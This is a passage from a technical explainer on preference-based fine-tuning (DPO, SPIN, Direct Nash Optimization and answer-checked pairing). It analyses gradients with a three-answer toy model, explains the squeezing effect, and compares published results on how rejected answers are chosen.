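The factor $w$ is the pair's weight. It equals 1/2 when the policy and the reference model are identical, and it falls towards zero as the chosen answer's implicit reward exceeds the rejected answer's by a larger margin.

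In the three-answer model, the difference between the two gradients is $(e_w - p) - (e_l - p) = e_w - e_l$. The probabilities cancel, so a pair changes only the logits of its own two answers:

| Rejected answer | How often the policy samples it | Change in the logits of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | (−1, 0, +1) |
| B | 0.3 | (0, −1, +1) |
| C | 0.1 | (0, 0, 0) |
| Average | | (−0.6, −0.3, +0.9) |

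Averaged over sampled rejected answers, the first update equals the SFT step multiplied by $\beta/2$. Optimizers such as RMSProp and Adam rescale the gradient, so this constant has little effect. With one sampled rejected answer per prompt, the first update amounts to an SFT step plus random noise.

This holds for any model and any length of answer, because the average gradient of a policy's log-probability over its own samples is zero:

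$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\frac{\nabla \pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)} = \nabla \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

If the negatives come from another distribution $q$, the pushes from the rejected answers no longer average to zero. In the three-answer model, their average push on the logits is $p - q$, before the pair weights. This lowers the logits of answers that $q$ produces more often than the policy does, and raises the logits of answers that $q$ produces less often.

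### With fresh negatives, DPO is close to SFT

Once the policy has moved away from the reference model, the weights differ from pair to pair and the match with SFT is no longer exact. Pan and colleagues worked out what remains of the match when the chosen answers stay fixed and every step uses new negatives from the current policy. Their Theorem 4.5 uses only the identity above and a linear approximation of the logistic function near zero, $\sigma(z) \approx \frac12 + \frac z4$.

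Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities, and $r_w$ and $r_l$ for the implicit rewards. The step becomes

$$-\nabla L_{\text{DPO}} \approx \beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\tfrac12 + \tfrac{r_l - r_w}{4}\Big)(g_w - g_l)\Big]$$

Multiplying this out gives the following terms:

- $\frac12 g_w$ is half the SFT step.
- $-\frac12 g_l$ averages to zero by the identity.
- $\frac14 r_w g_l$ also averages to zero. The two answers are independent given the prompt, so the average of the product is the product of the averages, and $g_l$ averages to zero.
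- $-\frac14 r_l g_l$ averages to $-\frac{\beta}{4}\nabla \text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, as differentiating the KL divergence confirms.
- $\frac14 (r_l - r_w)\,g_w$ slightly changes the strength of the SFT step.

Leaving out the last term gives

$$\nabla L_{\text{DPO}} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla\Big(L_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)$$

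So DPO with fixed chosen answers and freshly sampled rejected answers is approximately SFT with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. At $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty's coefficient is only 0.05. The theorem is consistent with the similar scores that Pan and colleagues measured for the two methods.

They expect the omitted term to be positive, which would strengthen the SFT step, but in the three-answer model it is negative. Suppose training has moved the policy to $(0.4, 0.3, 0.3)$. The chosen answer C now has three times its original probability, so its implicit reward is $\beta \log 3 = 1.10\beta$, while the average over fresh negatives is $0.17\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, this difference makes the SFT part about 5% weaker, so DPO reinforces a chosen answer slightly less once the policy has learned it.

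The theorem depends on three assumptions, and common training recipes break each of them.

1. The gap between the two implicit rewards has to be small, and a small $\beta$ alone doesn't guarantee that. When the chosen answer is ahead by 2, the true weight is 0.12 and the approximation gives zero. At $\beta = 0.1$, a gap of 2 corresponds to 20 units of log-probability, or 0.1 per token if both answers have 200 tokens and the gap builds up over one of them.
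2. The chosen and rejected answers must be independent given the prompt. A recipe that keeps a negative only if it scores below the chosen answer, or has a similar length, makes them dependent.
3. The negatives must follow the current policy's actual probabilities at every step. Many recipes sample at a temperature below 1, a setting that makes likely tokens even likelier. Pan and colleagues used 0.6 to generate the model's own answers for a separate experiment on mixing data. In the three-answer model, that turns $(0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$ into $(0.73, 0.23, 0.04)$, and the push $p - q$ becomes $(-0.13, +0.07, +0.06)$. Such negatives flatten the distribution from the first update on. Discarding samples that pass an answer check changes $q$ as well.

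### What stale negatives add

SPIN breaks the third assumption by design, because Chen and colleagues generated all of a round's negatives before training on them. Suppose again that the policy has moved from $(0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$ to $(0.4, 0.3, 0.3)$. An SFT step on C would now be $(-0.4, -0.3, +0.7)$, and fresh negatives would give the same average direction. But A still makes up 60% of the old negatives, so they give an average of $(-0.6, -0.3, +0.9)$. The difference is an extra push of $(-0.2, 0, +0.2)$.

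This is $p - q$ again, with the earlier policy as $q$, so it equals the change in the policy's probabilities since the negatives were generated. Stale negatives therefore act somewhat like momentum, pushing the policy further in the direction it has already moved. They push the probability of answer A down further because the policy used to give that answer more often.

The pair weights reduce this push by an amount that depends on $\beta$. At a weight of 1/2, the push on A's logit would be −0.1, leaving out the overall factor of $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight of the pair that rejects A falls only to 0.46, and the push is −0.092. With $\beta = 5$, the value in SPIN's last round, the weight is about 0.0005 and the push is close to zero.

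An extra push towards C does no harm when the dataset contains only C, but an extra push can do harm with the mixed dataset of the last section, $(0.3, 0.5, 0.2)$. SFT stops changing the policy once it matches that dataset. At that point, negatives freshly sampled from the current policy leave only a weak pull back towards the reference model, but negatives from the original policy still push by $(-0.3, +0.2, +0.1)$ before weighting. At $\beta = 1$ the weights cancel this push exactly. At $\beta = 0.1$ they barely reduce it, so the policy moves past the dataset, as SPIN's Theorem 5.4 predicts.

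On average, a SPIN round differs from SFT on the same answers only in the pair weights and this push. The push could therefore explain why SPIN kept improving a model that had stopped gaining from SFT, though Chen and colleagues didn't test it separately.

### The squeezing effect

Negatives borrowed from another model may be answers that the policy would almost never give. Pushing down such an answer has a side effect, which is easiest to see without a chosen answer. The table shows the three-answer policy after one gradient step of size 1 against a single answer:

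| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| After pushing down C, the least likely answer | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| After pushing down A, the most likely answer | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 |

Pushing down A spreads its probability over B and C, but pushing down C makes A more likely and B less likely, even though B is never a rejected answer in the training data. The step against C changes the logits by $(+0.6, +0.3, -0.9)$, raising the logits of A and B in proportion to their current probabilities. A's logit rises most, so A gains the probability that C lost and some of B's.

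Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, calls this the squeezing effect, a name from his earlier paper with Danica Sutherland. He reports that, for a softmax classifier with fixed input features, the rejected option is guaranteed to lose probability and the most likely of the other options is guaranteed to gain it. The effect tends to be stronger when the distribution is already concentrated on a few options and the rejected option was already unlikely. Both conditions are common in language models, which often put most of their probability on one or two next tokens.

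The effect also occurs outside DPO. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces it in ordinary multiclass logistic regression. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves, for a reinforcement-learning update, that penalizing a token raises the logit of the top-ranked alternative the most. *SPS* (2026) argues that in reinforcement learning this gradually concentrates the model's output and limits the range of solutions it tries.

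DPO also keeps pushing down a rejected answer's probability after the answer has become rare. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) show in *Rethinking DPO* that the loss can fall arbitrarily low if this probability goes to zero, whatever happens to the chosen answer. They also show that the gradient with respect to the rejected answer's probability grows as one over that probability, and they warn of unbounded updates. *SGDPO* (2025) derives a similar imbalance from the ratios of policy to reference probability, with a larger gradient on the rejected side once the two answers have separated.

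These gradients are with respect to probabilities, but training acts through the logits. The push on a rejected token's logit is proportional to one minus the token's probability, so it is bounded. It is close to its maximum for a token that the policy gives a very low probability, and 0.4 of the maximum for a token with a probability of 0.6. Only the pair weight $w$ reduces the push as training goes on.

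### Why pairing doesn't prevent it

In the first example, a DPO pair left the third answer's logit unchanged. Ren acknowledges that the squeezing effect cancels when the loss raises one option and lowers another in the same context. But he and others still observe the effect in DPO training, which he attributes to real answers being sequences of tokens.

Suppose the chosen answer begins "I think" and the rejected one "I don't believe". At the second word, the loss raises the probability of "think" and lowers that of "don't" in the same context, and the side effects cancel. From the third word on, the contexts differ, so the loss lowers the probability of each remaining rejected token in a context where it isn't raising that of any chosen token. Longer answers have more of these tokens.

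Ren tested this in a small model with a 16-token vocabulary that predicts each token from the one before. He trained it on random sequences, some marked as positive and others as negative. Training on positive sequences alone made the predictions flatter. Adding equally long negative sequences made them more peaked, because updates in many different places moved probability towards the same few high-probability tokens.

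On-policy negatives avoid this because of the zero-mean identity, which applies at every token position because the policy samples each token from its own distribution. In the three-answer model, the policy occasionally samples C, and pushing C down sharpens the distribution. It samples A far more often, and pushing A down flattens the distribution. Averaged over many samples, these effects cancel exactly. A borrowed negative that is always C sharpens the distribution every time. This is the main mechanistic argument for using the policy's own answers as negatives. The argument weakens as the negatives go stale, because an answer that was likely at the start of a round may be unlikely by its end.

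### Evidence from language models

Ren trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on two preference datasets, and tracked the probabilities of 14 kinds of response to 500 of the training prompts. After prolonged DPO, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers fell. The probabilities of rephrased answers and random strings of words also fell, and did so faster than under SFT at the same learning rate.

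To find out where the probability went, Ren built a sequence from the model's most likely next token at each position of the chosen answer. The sequence need not make sense as a sentence, but its probability rose steadily while the probability of nearly everything else fell. Ren links this concentration to the familiar tendency of models to repeat the same phrase over and over after long DPO training.

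One explanation for the fall in the chosen answer's probability is that many small effects add up. Training on its own pair raises the probability, although the rejected answer in that pair lowers it a little. The rejected answers to other prompts each lower it very slightly, and a dataset has thousands of them.

In a second experiment, Ren tested the supposed cause by running SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO, so that the rejected answers were no longer unlikely. Judge models compared this version with one given the usual SFT. Before DPO, it won about 47% of comparisons, as might be expected after training on worse answers. After four epochs (passes over the data) of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude 3. After six, the figures were 67% and 54%. The method requires training on rejected answers, which Ren considers risky if they contain harmful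 content. On-policy negatives don't need this step, because they are already likely under the policy.

### A result that points the other way

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, found that DPO on programming tasks gave better results when the rejected answers came from smaller models than when they came from the model being trained. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, first with SFT on GPT-4o's solutions and then with DPO, and the result held at every size. The chosen answer was always a working GPT-4o program, and the rejected answer was always a program that failed a test. Only the model that wrote the failing program varied. If squeezing decided how well the model performs, the model's own rejected answers should have given better results.

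Using gibberish as the rejected answer gave almost the same results as further SFT on the chosen answers for the three larger models, and about one point better for the 7B model. Gibberish should be an extreme case of squeezing, because the policy would practically never produce it. Pushing down very unlikely text evidently did little harm in short training runs like these, with a single pass over 24,248 pairs.

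Their scores still show a pattern that the squeezing effect would predict. Each cell below gives the percentage of problems solved when the model always takes its most likely token, followed by the average when it samples its answers:

| Model | Further SFT only | DPO, own negatives | DPO, negatives from a 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 59.6 / 56.3 | 58.6 / 52.7 | 60.5 / 58.5 |
| 14B | 62.5 / 60.9 | 63.3 / 58.2 | 64.2 / 62.5 |
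| 32B | 66.0 / 64.5 | 65.8 / 63.1 | 65.8 / 65.1 |
| 72B | 66.5 / 65.0 | 68.0 / 65.1 | 68.3 / 67.3 |

Training each model on its own negatives widened the gap between its score when it took its most likely tokens and its score when it sampled. For example, the 14B model beat further SFT by 0.8 points when it took its most likely tokens but fell 2.7 points behind when it sampled. With the small model's negatives, the gap was narrower than after SFT for three of the four models and about the same for the 14B model. We would expect this if a model's own negatives spread its probability out and unlikely negatives concentrate it. Concentration helps when the most likely program tends to be right, but it led to repetition in Ren's open-ended dialogues.

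Cai and colleagues explain their result differently. In a real network, answers share features, which the three-answer model ignores. If the task is to return the largest number in a list, a program that returns the smallest number differs from the solution in exactly the respect that matters. A program that returns the largest number, or zero if every number is negative, shares most of what makes the solution correct, so lowering its probability teaches the model less. Such near misses tend to be likely under the reference model. Cai and colleagues tested this directly on the 14B model by taking eight candidate programs per prompt from a 1.5B model and choosing the rejected one by its likelihood under the reference model. Favoring unlikely candidates gave a score of 63.1, and favoring likely ones gave 61.9. The squeezing effect could also have contributed to this difference.

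### Measuring the two halves separately

Tracking probabilities shows only the combined effect of the chosen and rejected answers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, separated their effects by splitting the DPO gradient into its two parts, one for each answer. They let a training run finish and recorded the final model's answers to held-out prompts. Then, at earlier checkpoints, they calculated whether a small step along each part alone would make those final answers more likely. The calculation is an inner product of two gradients, and for the full update it matched the actual change after one step almost perfectly.

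For DPO on ready-made pairs, the effects of the two parts depended on the prompts. On held-out prompts from the training dataset, the chosen part moved the model towards its final answers, and the rejected part made no clear contribution. On prompts from a different dataset, the chosen part moved the model towards its final answers early in training, while the rejected part worked against this. The two switched roles later in training, in both Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B.

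A part could work against the final answers and still be useful. Win rates fell when the researchers removed the rejected part early in training, and also when they removed the chosen part late in training. Each part seems to have limited the other's effect.

Wang and colleagues also examined training with negatives alone, which developers use to make a model forget information. There, the rejected part steadily moved the model towards its final answers, so the redistribution that Ren describes can steer a whole run when nothing opposes it. PPO and GRPO are reinforcement-learning methods that sample answers from the current policy, then make the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. In both, the negative part did not steer the run and mostly offset the positive part throughout training. Wang and colleagues therefore warn against using the effect of a single update to explain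 a whole run. Their measure shows which part led the model to its final answers, but not whether those answers were good. They also didn't test fixed-chosen pairing with the policy's own negatives.

These measurements fit the theory that the chosen answers have most of the effect early in training and on familiar prompts, and they fit Ren's claim that the rejected answers matter more later. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle both images and text, likewise traces squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model already separates from the chosen ones. The loss on such a pair is small, but the rejected part of its gradient can still be large and noisy.

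Ren and the vision-language paper treat this late influence as something to reduce, but Wang and colleagues think it may help DPO generalize to unfamiliar prompts. They tested a version of DPO that gradually shifts weight from the chosen part to the rejected part, and it had higher AlpacaEval win rates than standard DPO on all three models they tried.

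## Deciding which answer is rejected: a fixed rule, a judge or an answer check

DPO makes the rejected answer less probable relative to the chosen one, whether or not it is the worse of the two. Fixed-chosen pairing rejects an answer because the policy generated it. Two other rules evaluate the answer itself, either by having a judge score the candidates or, for tasks such as mathematics and programming, by having a program check the result.

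A question from the GSM8K training set shows how much the rules differ. Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the question asks for the total, which is 72. Suppose a teacher writes one solution (T) and the policy writes five (S1 to S5). The solutions and scores are invented:

| | Solution | Final answer | Judge's score (0 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | Finds 24 for May and adds 48, with some padding | 72 | 5 |
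| S1 | The same steps in two short lines | 72 | 6 |
| S2 | The right steps, with a lot of repetition | 72 | 4 |
| S3 | Says half of 48 is 26, then says 48 + 26 = 72 | 72 | 3 |
| S4 | Doubles instead of halving: 96 for May, 48 + 96 = 144 | 144 | 2 |
| S5 | Finds 24 for May and stops | 24 | 2 |

### When the policy writes the better answer

Fixed-chosen pairing turns these solutions into five pairs, with T chosen over each of S1 to S5. SPIN samples only one answer per prompt, so it would produce only one of these pairs. The pairs with S4 and S5 steer the policy away from real mistakes, but the pair with S1 lowers the probability of S1, the best solution in the table, relative to T.

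This is not an error by SPIN's standard, because S1 may be less typical of the dataset than T. The rule does harm when the goal is good answers rather than answers that resemble the teacher's. The two goals rarely conflict while the policy is much weaker than the teacher, but do so more often as the policy improves.

In *Direct Nash Optimization*, Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024) had the teacher model, GPT-4-Turbo, score its own answer to each prompt and five answers from a 7-billion-parameter student. Before training, an average of 0.49 of the five student answers beat the teacher's. Two rounds later, the average was 1.90 with the full method and 1.31 with a version trained only on pairs where the teacher's answer had scored higher. If GPT-4-Turbo's scores are right, a fixed rule that always rejected the student's answer would have rejected the better answer in about 10% of pairs before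 training and in 26% to 38% two rounds later.

### Direct Nash Optimization

Rosset and colleagues let a judge decide which answer is better. Their theory starts from the fact that preferences can be circular: a judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no single score per answer can express that. They therefore define an answer's reward as the probability that it beats an answer from the current policy $\pi_t$:

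$$r_t(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_t}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big]$$

Here $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$ is the probability that the judge prefers $y$ to $y'$. Each round should produce the policy $\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\exp(r_t(x,y)/\eta)$. This has the same form as the solutions behind DPO and SPIN, with $\eta$ in place of $\beta$. If every round produced exactly this policy, the average of all the policies would approach a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

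Nobody can compute this reward for every possible answer, so the practical algorithm approximates the update with repeated DPO:

1. The developers split the prompts into one part per round, and GPT-4-Turbo writes one answer to each prompt. The main experiment used about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts in three parts.
2. The current policy writes five answers to each prompt in the round's part.
3. GPT-4-Turbo scores all six answers side by side on a six-point scale.
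4. Any answer that scores 5 or 6 can be chosen. Its rejected partner must score at least two points lower, or one point lower if the chosen answer came from the student.
5. Some earlier pairs go back into the data, up to 30% of the previous round's pairs and 15% of those from the round before it.
6. The policy trains on the pairs with the DPO loss for at most one pass, with the current policy as the reference model.
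7. The trained policy writes the answers for the next round. At the end, the developers keep the version that does best on validation data.

The margin in step 4 is there because the theory and the DPO loss use different labels. In the theory, the label for a pair is $\sigma(r_t(x,y_w) - r_t(x,y_l))$. Both rewards are win rates between 0 and 1, so the label can't exceed $\sigma(1) = 0.73$, whereas the DPO loss treats it as 1. Rosset and colleagues argue that multiplying the rewards and $\eta$ by the same constant brings the label closer to 1 without changing the target policy, and that keeping only pairs with a wide gap limits how large the constant has to be. They also tested a margin on ready-made pairs, where training on the 42,000 with a wide gap gave an AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 11.6%, compared with 9.6% for all 63,000.

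In the clip example, T and S1 both reach the threshold of 5. T can be chosen over S3, S4 and S5. S1 can be chosen over S2, S3, S4 and S5, and now also over T, because a one-point lead is enough when the student's answer is chosen. This gives eight pairs.

### What the judge added in the original experiments

Rosset and colleagues compared the full method with two restricted versions, both of which always use the teacher's answer as the chosen one. One is their re-implementation of SPIN. The other, DNO-Restrictive, drops a pair unless the judge rates the teacher's answer higher. All the models started from Orca-2.5, a fine-tuned Mistral 7B. AlpacaEval 2 reports a raw win rate and a length-controlled one, which corrects for the judge model's bias towards long answers.

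| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.76 | 6.99 | 6.88 |
| DPO on ready-made pairs | 19.49 | 18.22 | 7.38 |
| Teacher always chosen (SPIN) | 16.18 | 16.13 | 7.55 |
| Teacher chosen only if the judge agrees | 21.61 | 19.21 | 7.46 |
| Full method | 22.59 | 24.97 | 7.48 |

A larger run with about 600,000 prompts and six rounds reached a length-controlled win rate of 33.05% against GPT-4-Turbo.

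Rosset and colleagues conclude that the student must be able to learn from comparisons in which it beats the teacher. Admitting such pairs raises the raw win rate by 5.8 points, which supports their conclusion. But it raises the length-controlled win rate by only 1.0 point, while dropping the pairs that the judge disputed raises it by 5.4. SPIN scores slightly higher on MT-Bench, which has just 80 questions. SPIN also had far more data, about 100,000 pairs in the third round compared with 9,900 for DNO-Restrictive, so label quality was not the only difference.

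Both SPIN and the full method made the model worse at math. The starting model solved 63.5% of GSM8K problems, compared with 44.8% after SPIN and 54.2% after the full method. Judging answers to general instructions evidently doesn't prevent a model from losing a skill it already has. SPIN's original gain on GSM8K was with a much weaker starting model.

### The 2026 study

Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, rebuilt the algorithm from its published description and tried it on two other models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1. GPT-4o wrote the teacher's answers and scored the candidates. The team used 63,967 UltraFeedback prompts split into three parts, with five student answers per prompt, $\beta = 0.1$ and one pass per round. They trained low-rank adapters, which are small sets of added weights, instead of the whole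 model. They also narrowed the one-point exception so that it applies only when a student's answer beats the teacher's, not when it beats another student answer.

Over three rounds, Llama's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3%, while Mistral's rose from 6.8% to 18.4%. The untrained Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 41.4% on the same test. The average answer also grew from 2,237 to 3,786 characters for Llama and from 1,375 to 7,506 for Mistral.

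Tsai and colleagues compared the pairing rules on Llama in a separate set of runs:

| Rule | Length-controlled, vs. GPT-4o | Raw, vs. GPT-4o | Length-controlled, vs. GPT-4-0613 | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 43.90 | 41.77 | 69.46 | 5,324 |
| Teacher always chosen | 35.17 | 41.99 | 50.30 | 3,207 |
| Teacher chosen only if the judge agrees | 37.98 | 38.62 | 60.16 | 4,802 |
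| No teacher answers | 36.97 | 40.91 | 55.36 | 2,648 |

The length-controlled scores put the first three rules in the same order as Rosset and colleagues found. They found that dropping disputed pairs gave the larger gain, but here, against GPT-4o, it adds 2.8 points while letting the student's answers be chosen adds 5.9. By raw win rate, the fixed rule of always choosing the teacher's answer does as well as the full method. The full method's advantage over that rule therefore depends entirely on the length correction, which nobody has validated for answers as long as the full method's.

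The sizes of these differences are also uncertain. Each result comes from one training run. When the team used the same two-point margin in another pipeline, which capped the number of training steps, the model scored 37.7% instead of 43.9%, a gap almost as large as those between rules. Switching between two learning rates changed win rates against GPT-4-0613 by 5 to 10 points. The "teacher always chosen" run used GPT-4o's answers, whereas the original SPIN recipe uses the model's SFT data.

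Sampling from one to seven student answers per prompt changed the length-controlled score against GPT-4o by at most 2.1 points, although the number of pairs varied tenfold. Leaving out the pairs from earlier rounds lowered the score by 9.9 points compared with a matched run.

### What the rising share of student answers means

Tsai and colleagues also counted the new pairs in each round. For Mistral, the share in which a student's answer was the chosen one rose from 33.45% to 77.01%:

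| Mistral 7B | Teacher over student | Student over teacher | Student over student | Student's answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 42,576 | 2,273 | 19,129 | 33.45% |
| Round 2 | 20,450 | 5,518 | 24,943 | 59.83% |
| Round 3 | 6,268 | 2,581 | 18,412 | 77.01% |

Most of the pairs behind the last figure compare two student answers, so it does not mean that the student beat the teacher three times out of four. Among pairs with one student answer and one teacher answer, the student's was chosen in 5% in round 1 and 29% in round 3. For Llama, the shares were 9% and 56%.

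The student's 77% share of the chosen answers is also less impressive than it looks, because each prompt has five student answers and only one from the teacher. If all six were equally good on average and the margins were equal, the student would supply the chosen answer in five sixths of the pairs, or 83%. The 77% is therefore consistent with a student that is still behind the teacher, as are the average scores in round 3, which were 4.13 for the student and 4.66 for the teacher.

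Tsai and colleagues add further cautions. The one-point margin inflates the number of student answers counted as beating the teacher's. But GPT-4o tends to rate its own answers highly, and the teacher's answer was always last in the list, so any bias towards the last position would have favoured only that answer. For Llama, the teacher's average score fell from 4.86 to 4.26 over the three rounds, although its answers were fixed in advance. The prompts differed between rounds and the judge saw all six answers together, so the fall could come from harder prompts or from comparison with better student answers.

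Even with these cautions, the counts are evidence against using the fixed rule in later rounds. By the third round, the judge preferred Llama's answer in more than half of the teacher–student pairs that passed the margins, and a fixed rule would have reversed all of those labels.

### Which judge, and at what cost

In both studies, the teacher also judged the training answers and the final benchmark, where it was also an opponent. Part of the gain may therefore come from the students learning to write more like the judge. Tsai and colleagues tested part of this by having Llama 3.1 70B Instruct score the candidates for the Llama student and Mistral Large 2 score those for the Mistral student. The Llama student kept 62% of its length-controlled gain against GPT-4o, and the Mistral student kept 82%. GPT-4o was still the final judge, so the test doesn't remove the concern, but it shows that scoring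 doesn't require a proprietary model.

A judge can be much smaller than the model being trained. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* describes labeling Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2's answers with PairRM, a 0.4-billion-parameter preference model, and using no teacher answers. The trained model reached a length-controlled win rate of 28.53% against GPT-4-Turbo. In Tsai and colleagues' runs, removing the teacher's answers lowered the score by 6.9 points, so teacher answers seem useful but not essential.

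Most of the extra work in using a judge is scoring the candidates. Tsai and colleagues' three rounds took 35 to 45 hours on four A100 GPUs and about 126,000 calls to GPT-4o, half to write the teacher's answers and half to score the candidates. Fixed-chosen pairing needs only the teacher's answers, which often already exist.

### Why rejecting wrong answers is different

If a question has a known answer, a program can decide whether the policy's answer is wrong. The rejected answers then affect the policy differently from the first update on. The last section showed that pushing down samples from the current policy has no effect on average, because the pushes cancel. Once a checker removes the correct samples, they no longer cancel. Write $p$ for the probability that the policy answers a given prompt correctly. Averaging over wrong samples only,

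$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y) \,\big|\, y \text{ wrong}\big] = \frac{\sum_{y \text{ wrong}} \nabla \pi_\theta(y)}{1-p} = \nabla \log (1-p)$$

Before the pair weights, the rejected half of the DPO gradient is $\nabla p/(1-p)$, which directly raises the probability $p$ of a correct answer. Under fixed-chosen pairing, by contrast, all the information about quality in the first update comes from the chosen answer.

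In the three-answer policy from the last section, A, B and C have probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Suppose the teacher always writes C, but B is also correct. Under fixed-chosen pairing, the average change in the logits is (−0.6, −0.3, +0.9), so B's logit falls even though B is correct. If a checker allows only A to be rejected, the change is (−1, 0, +1), and B's logit stays the same. The fixed rule therefore trains the policy away from correct answers that differ from the teacher's, while the checker keeps them from being rejected.

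In the clip example, a checker would reject only S4 and S5. If only the teacher's solution, T, can be the chosen answer, there are two possible pairs, T over S4 and T over S5. If the policy's own correct solutions, S1, S2 and S3, can be chosen too, there are eight.

One of those winners, S3, reached 72 through two mistakes that canceled out, which a check of the final answer can't detect. The problem is worse for multiple-choice questions, where guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time. A stricter check covers the reasoning as well. *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher* (2026) describes a language model judge with a narrower question to decide. It receives the problem, the reference answer and the whole solution, and accepts the solution only if both the answer and the reasoning are sound. It agreed with the majority of four human annotators on 192 of 200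 mathematics solutions.

### Wrong solutions as negatives in 2024

Setlur, Garg and colleagues tested the simplest answer-checked recipe in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (2024). GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote new mathematics problems with solutions, and the researchers used these for SFT of DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama2-7B. Each SFT model then attempted the same problems. The chosen answer was always the GPT-4 or Gemini solution, and the rejected answer was one of the SFT model's own solutions with a wrong final answer.

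This did not improve on SFT. Tuning $\beta$ helped but did not fully prevent a decline, and the results got worse as the number of problems grew. Setlur and colleagues attribute this to comparing whole solutions. DPO lowers the relative probability of every step in a wrong solution, including the correct ones, and raises that of every step in the chosen solution, including any irrelevant or wrong ones.

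Their remedy is to find the step where a solution goes wrong. For each of eight wrong solutions to a problem, they sampled continuations from every step and estimated the chance that at least one of five attempts would reach the right answer. They cut the solution off after the first step with the lowest estimate and used the shortened text as the rejected answer. In S4, the cut would come after the step that gives 96 clips for May. It would remove the addition that follows, which is correct arithmetic, so training would not penalize it.

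With these negatives, the models did as well as SFT would on about eight times as much synthetic data. Training on the policy's own correct solutions, without negatives, was equivalent to using about twice as much data. So the policy's errors contained useful information, but labeling them only as "wrong" was too coarse to make use of it. The method needs many extra samples per step to produce its finer labels.

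In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) took both the chosen and the rejected answers from the policy. In each round, Llama-2-70B-chat wrote 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 GSM8K training problems. Solutions whose final answer matched the reference could be chosen, and the rest could be rejected. They also added the dataset's human-written solution to the possible chosen answers, so that problems the model never solved could still produce pairs. Unlike SPIN, this method can work with only a reference final answer, as it did on the science questions of ARC-Challenge.

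Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 55.6% to 73.1% after one round and to 81.6% after four. Three rounds raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge from 77.8% to 86.7% and on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 12.5% to 20.8%.

Plain DPO did much worse here too. On the first round's GSM8K pairs it reached 61.8%, less than the 65.2% from SFT on the chosen solutions alone, and on MATH it ended slightly below the starting model. The good results came from adding an SFT term for the chosen answer to the DPO loss. The probability of the chosen GSM8K solutions rose during training with this term and fell without it. SFT alone made the wrong solutions more probable along with the right ones.

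Plain DPO can handle a pair badly even when a verified label ensures that the rejected answer is wrong. Setlur and colleagues addressed this failure by changing the rejected answers, and Pang and colleagues by changing the loss.

### Running out of wrong answers

Answer checks produce no pair for many prompts, a problem the fixed rule avoids. In Pang and colleagues' ARC-Challenge runs, the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 11,000 and then 5,000, as the model made mistakes on fewer questions. They raised the sampling temperature in later rounds partly to get more wrong answers.

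Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *DIAG*, give a formula for this. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$ and makes $K$ independent attempts, the chance of getting at least one right and one wrong solution is

$$1 - p^K - (1-p)^K$$

With five attempts, the chance of getting at least one correct and one wrong answer is 94% at $p = 0.5$, 41% at $p = 0.9$ and 5% at $p = 0.99$. It is also 41% at $p = 0.1$, because all five attempts are often wrong. If a teacher's solution can always serve as the chosen answer, one wrong attempt is enough, and the chance becomes $1 - p^K$. This raises it to nearly 100% for hard questions with $p = 0.1$, but makes almost no difference for easy ones.

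DIAG addresses this by changing the questions. After each round, a teacher reads a wrong solution to a problem that the student sometimes solves, then writes a new problem of similar difficulty that tests the same misunderstanding. Topics that have produced many usable pairs get more of the new problems. If few prompts yield pairs, the method generates more problems on random topics. The teacher also supplies the reference answers, so a mistake by the teacher could cause a correct student solution to be rejected.

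### Wrong answers from other models

Several successors keep the answer check but no longer use the student's own mistakes. *Harnessing Negative Signals* (2025) describes a method in which a teacher attempts each problem until it succeeds. The successful attempt becomes the chosen answer, and one of the earlier failures becomes the rejected one. The teacher writes both answers, so the label can't depend on who wrote them.

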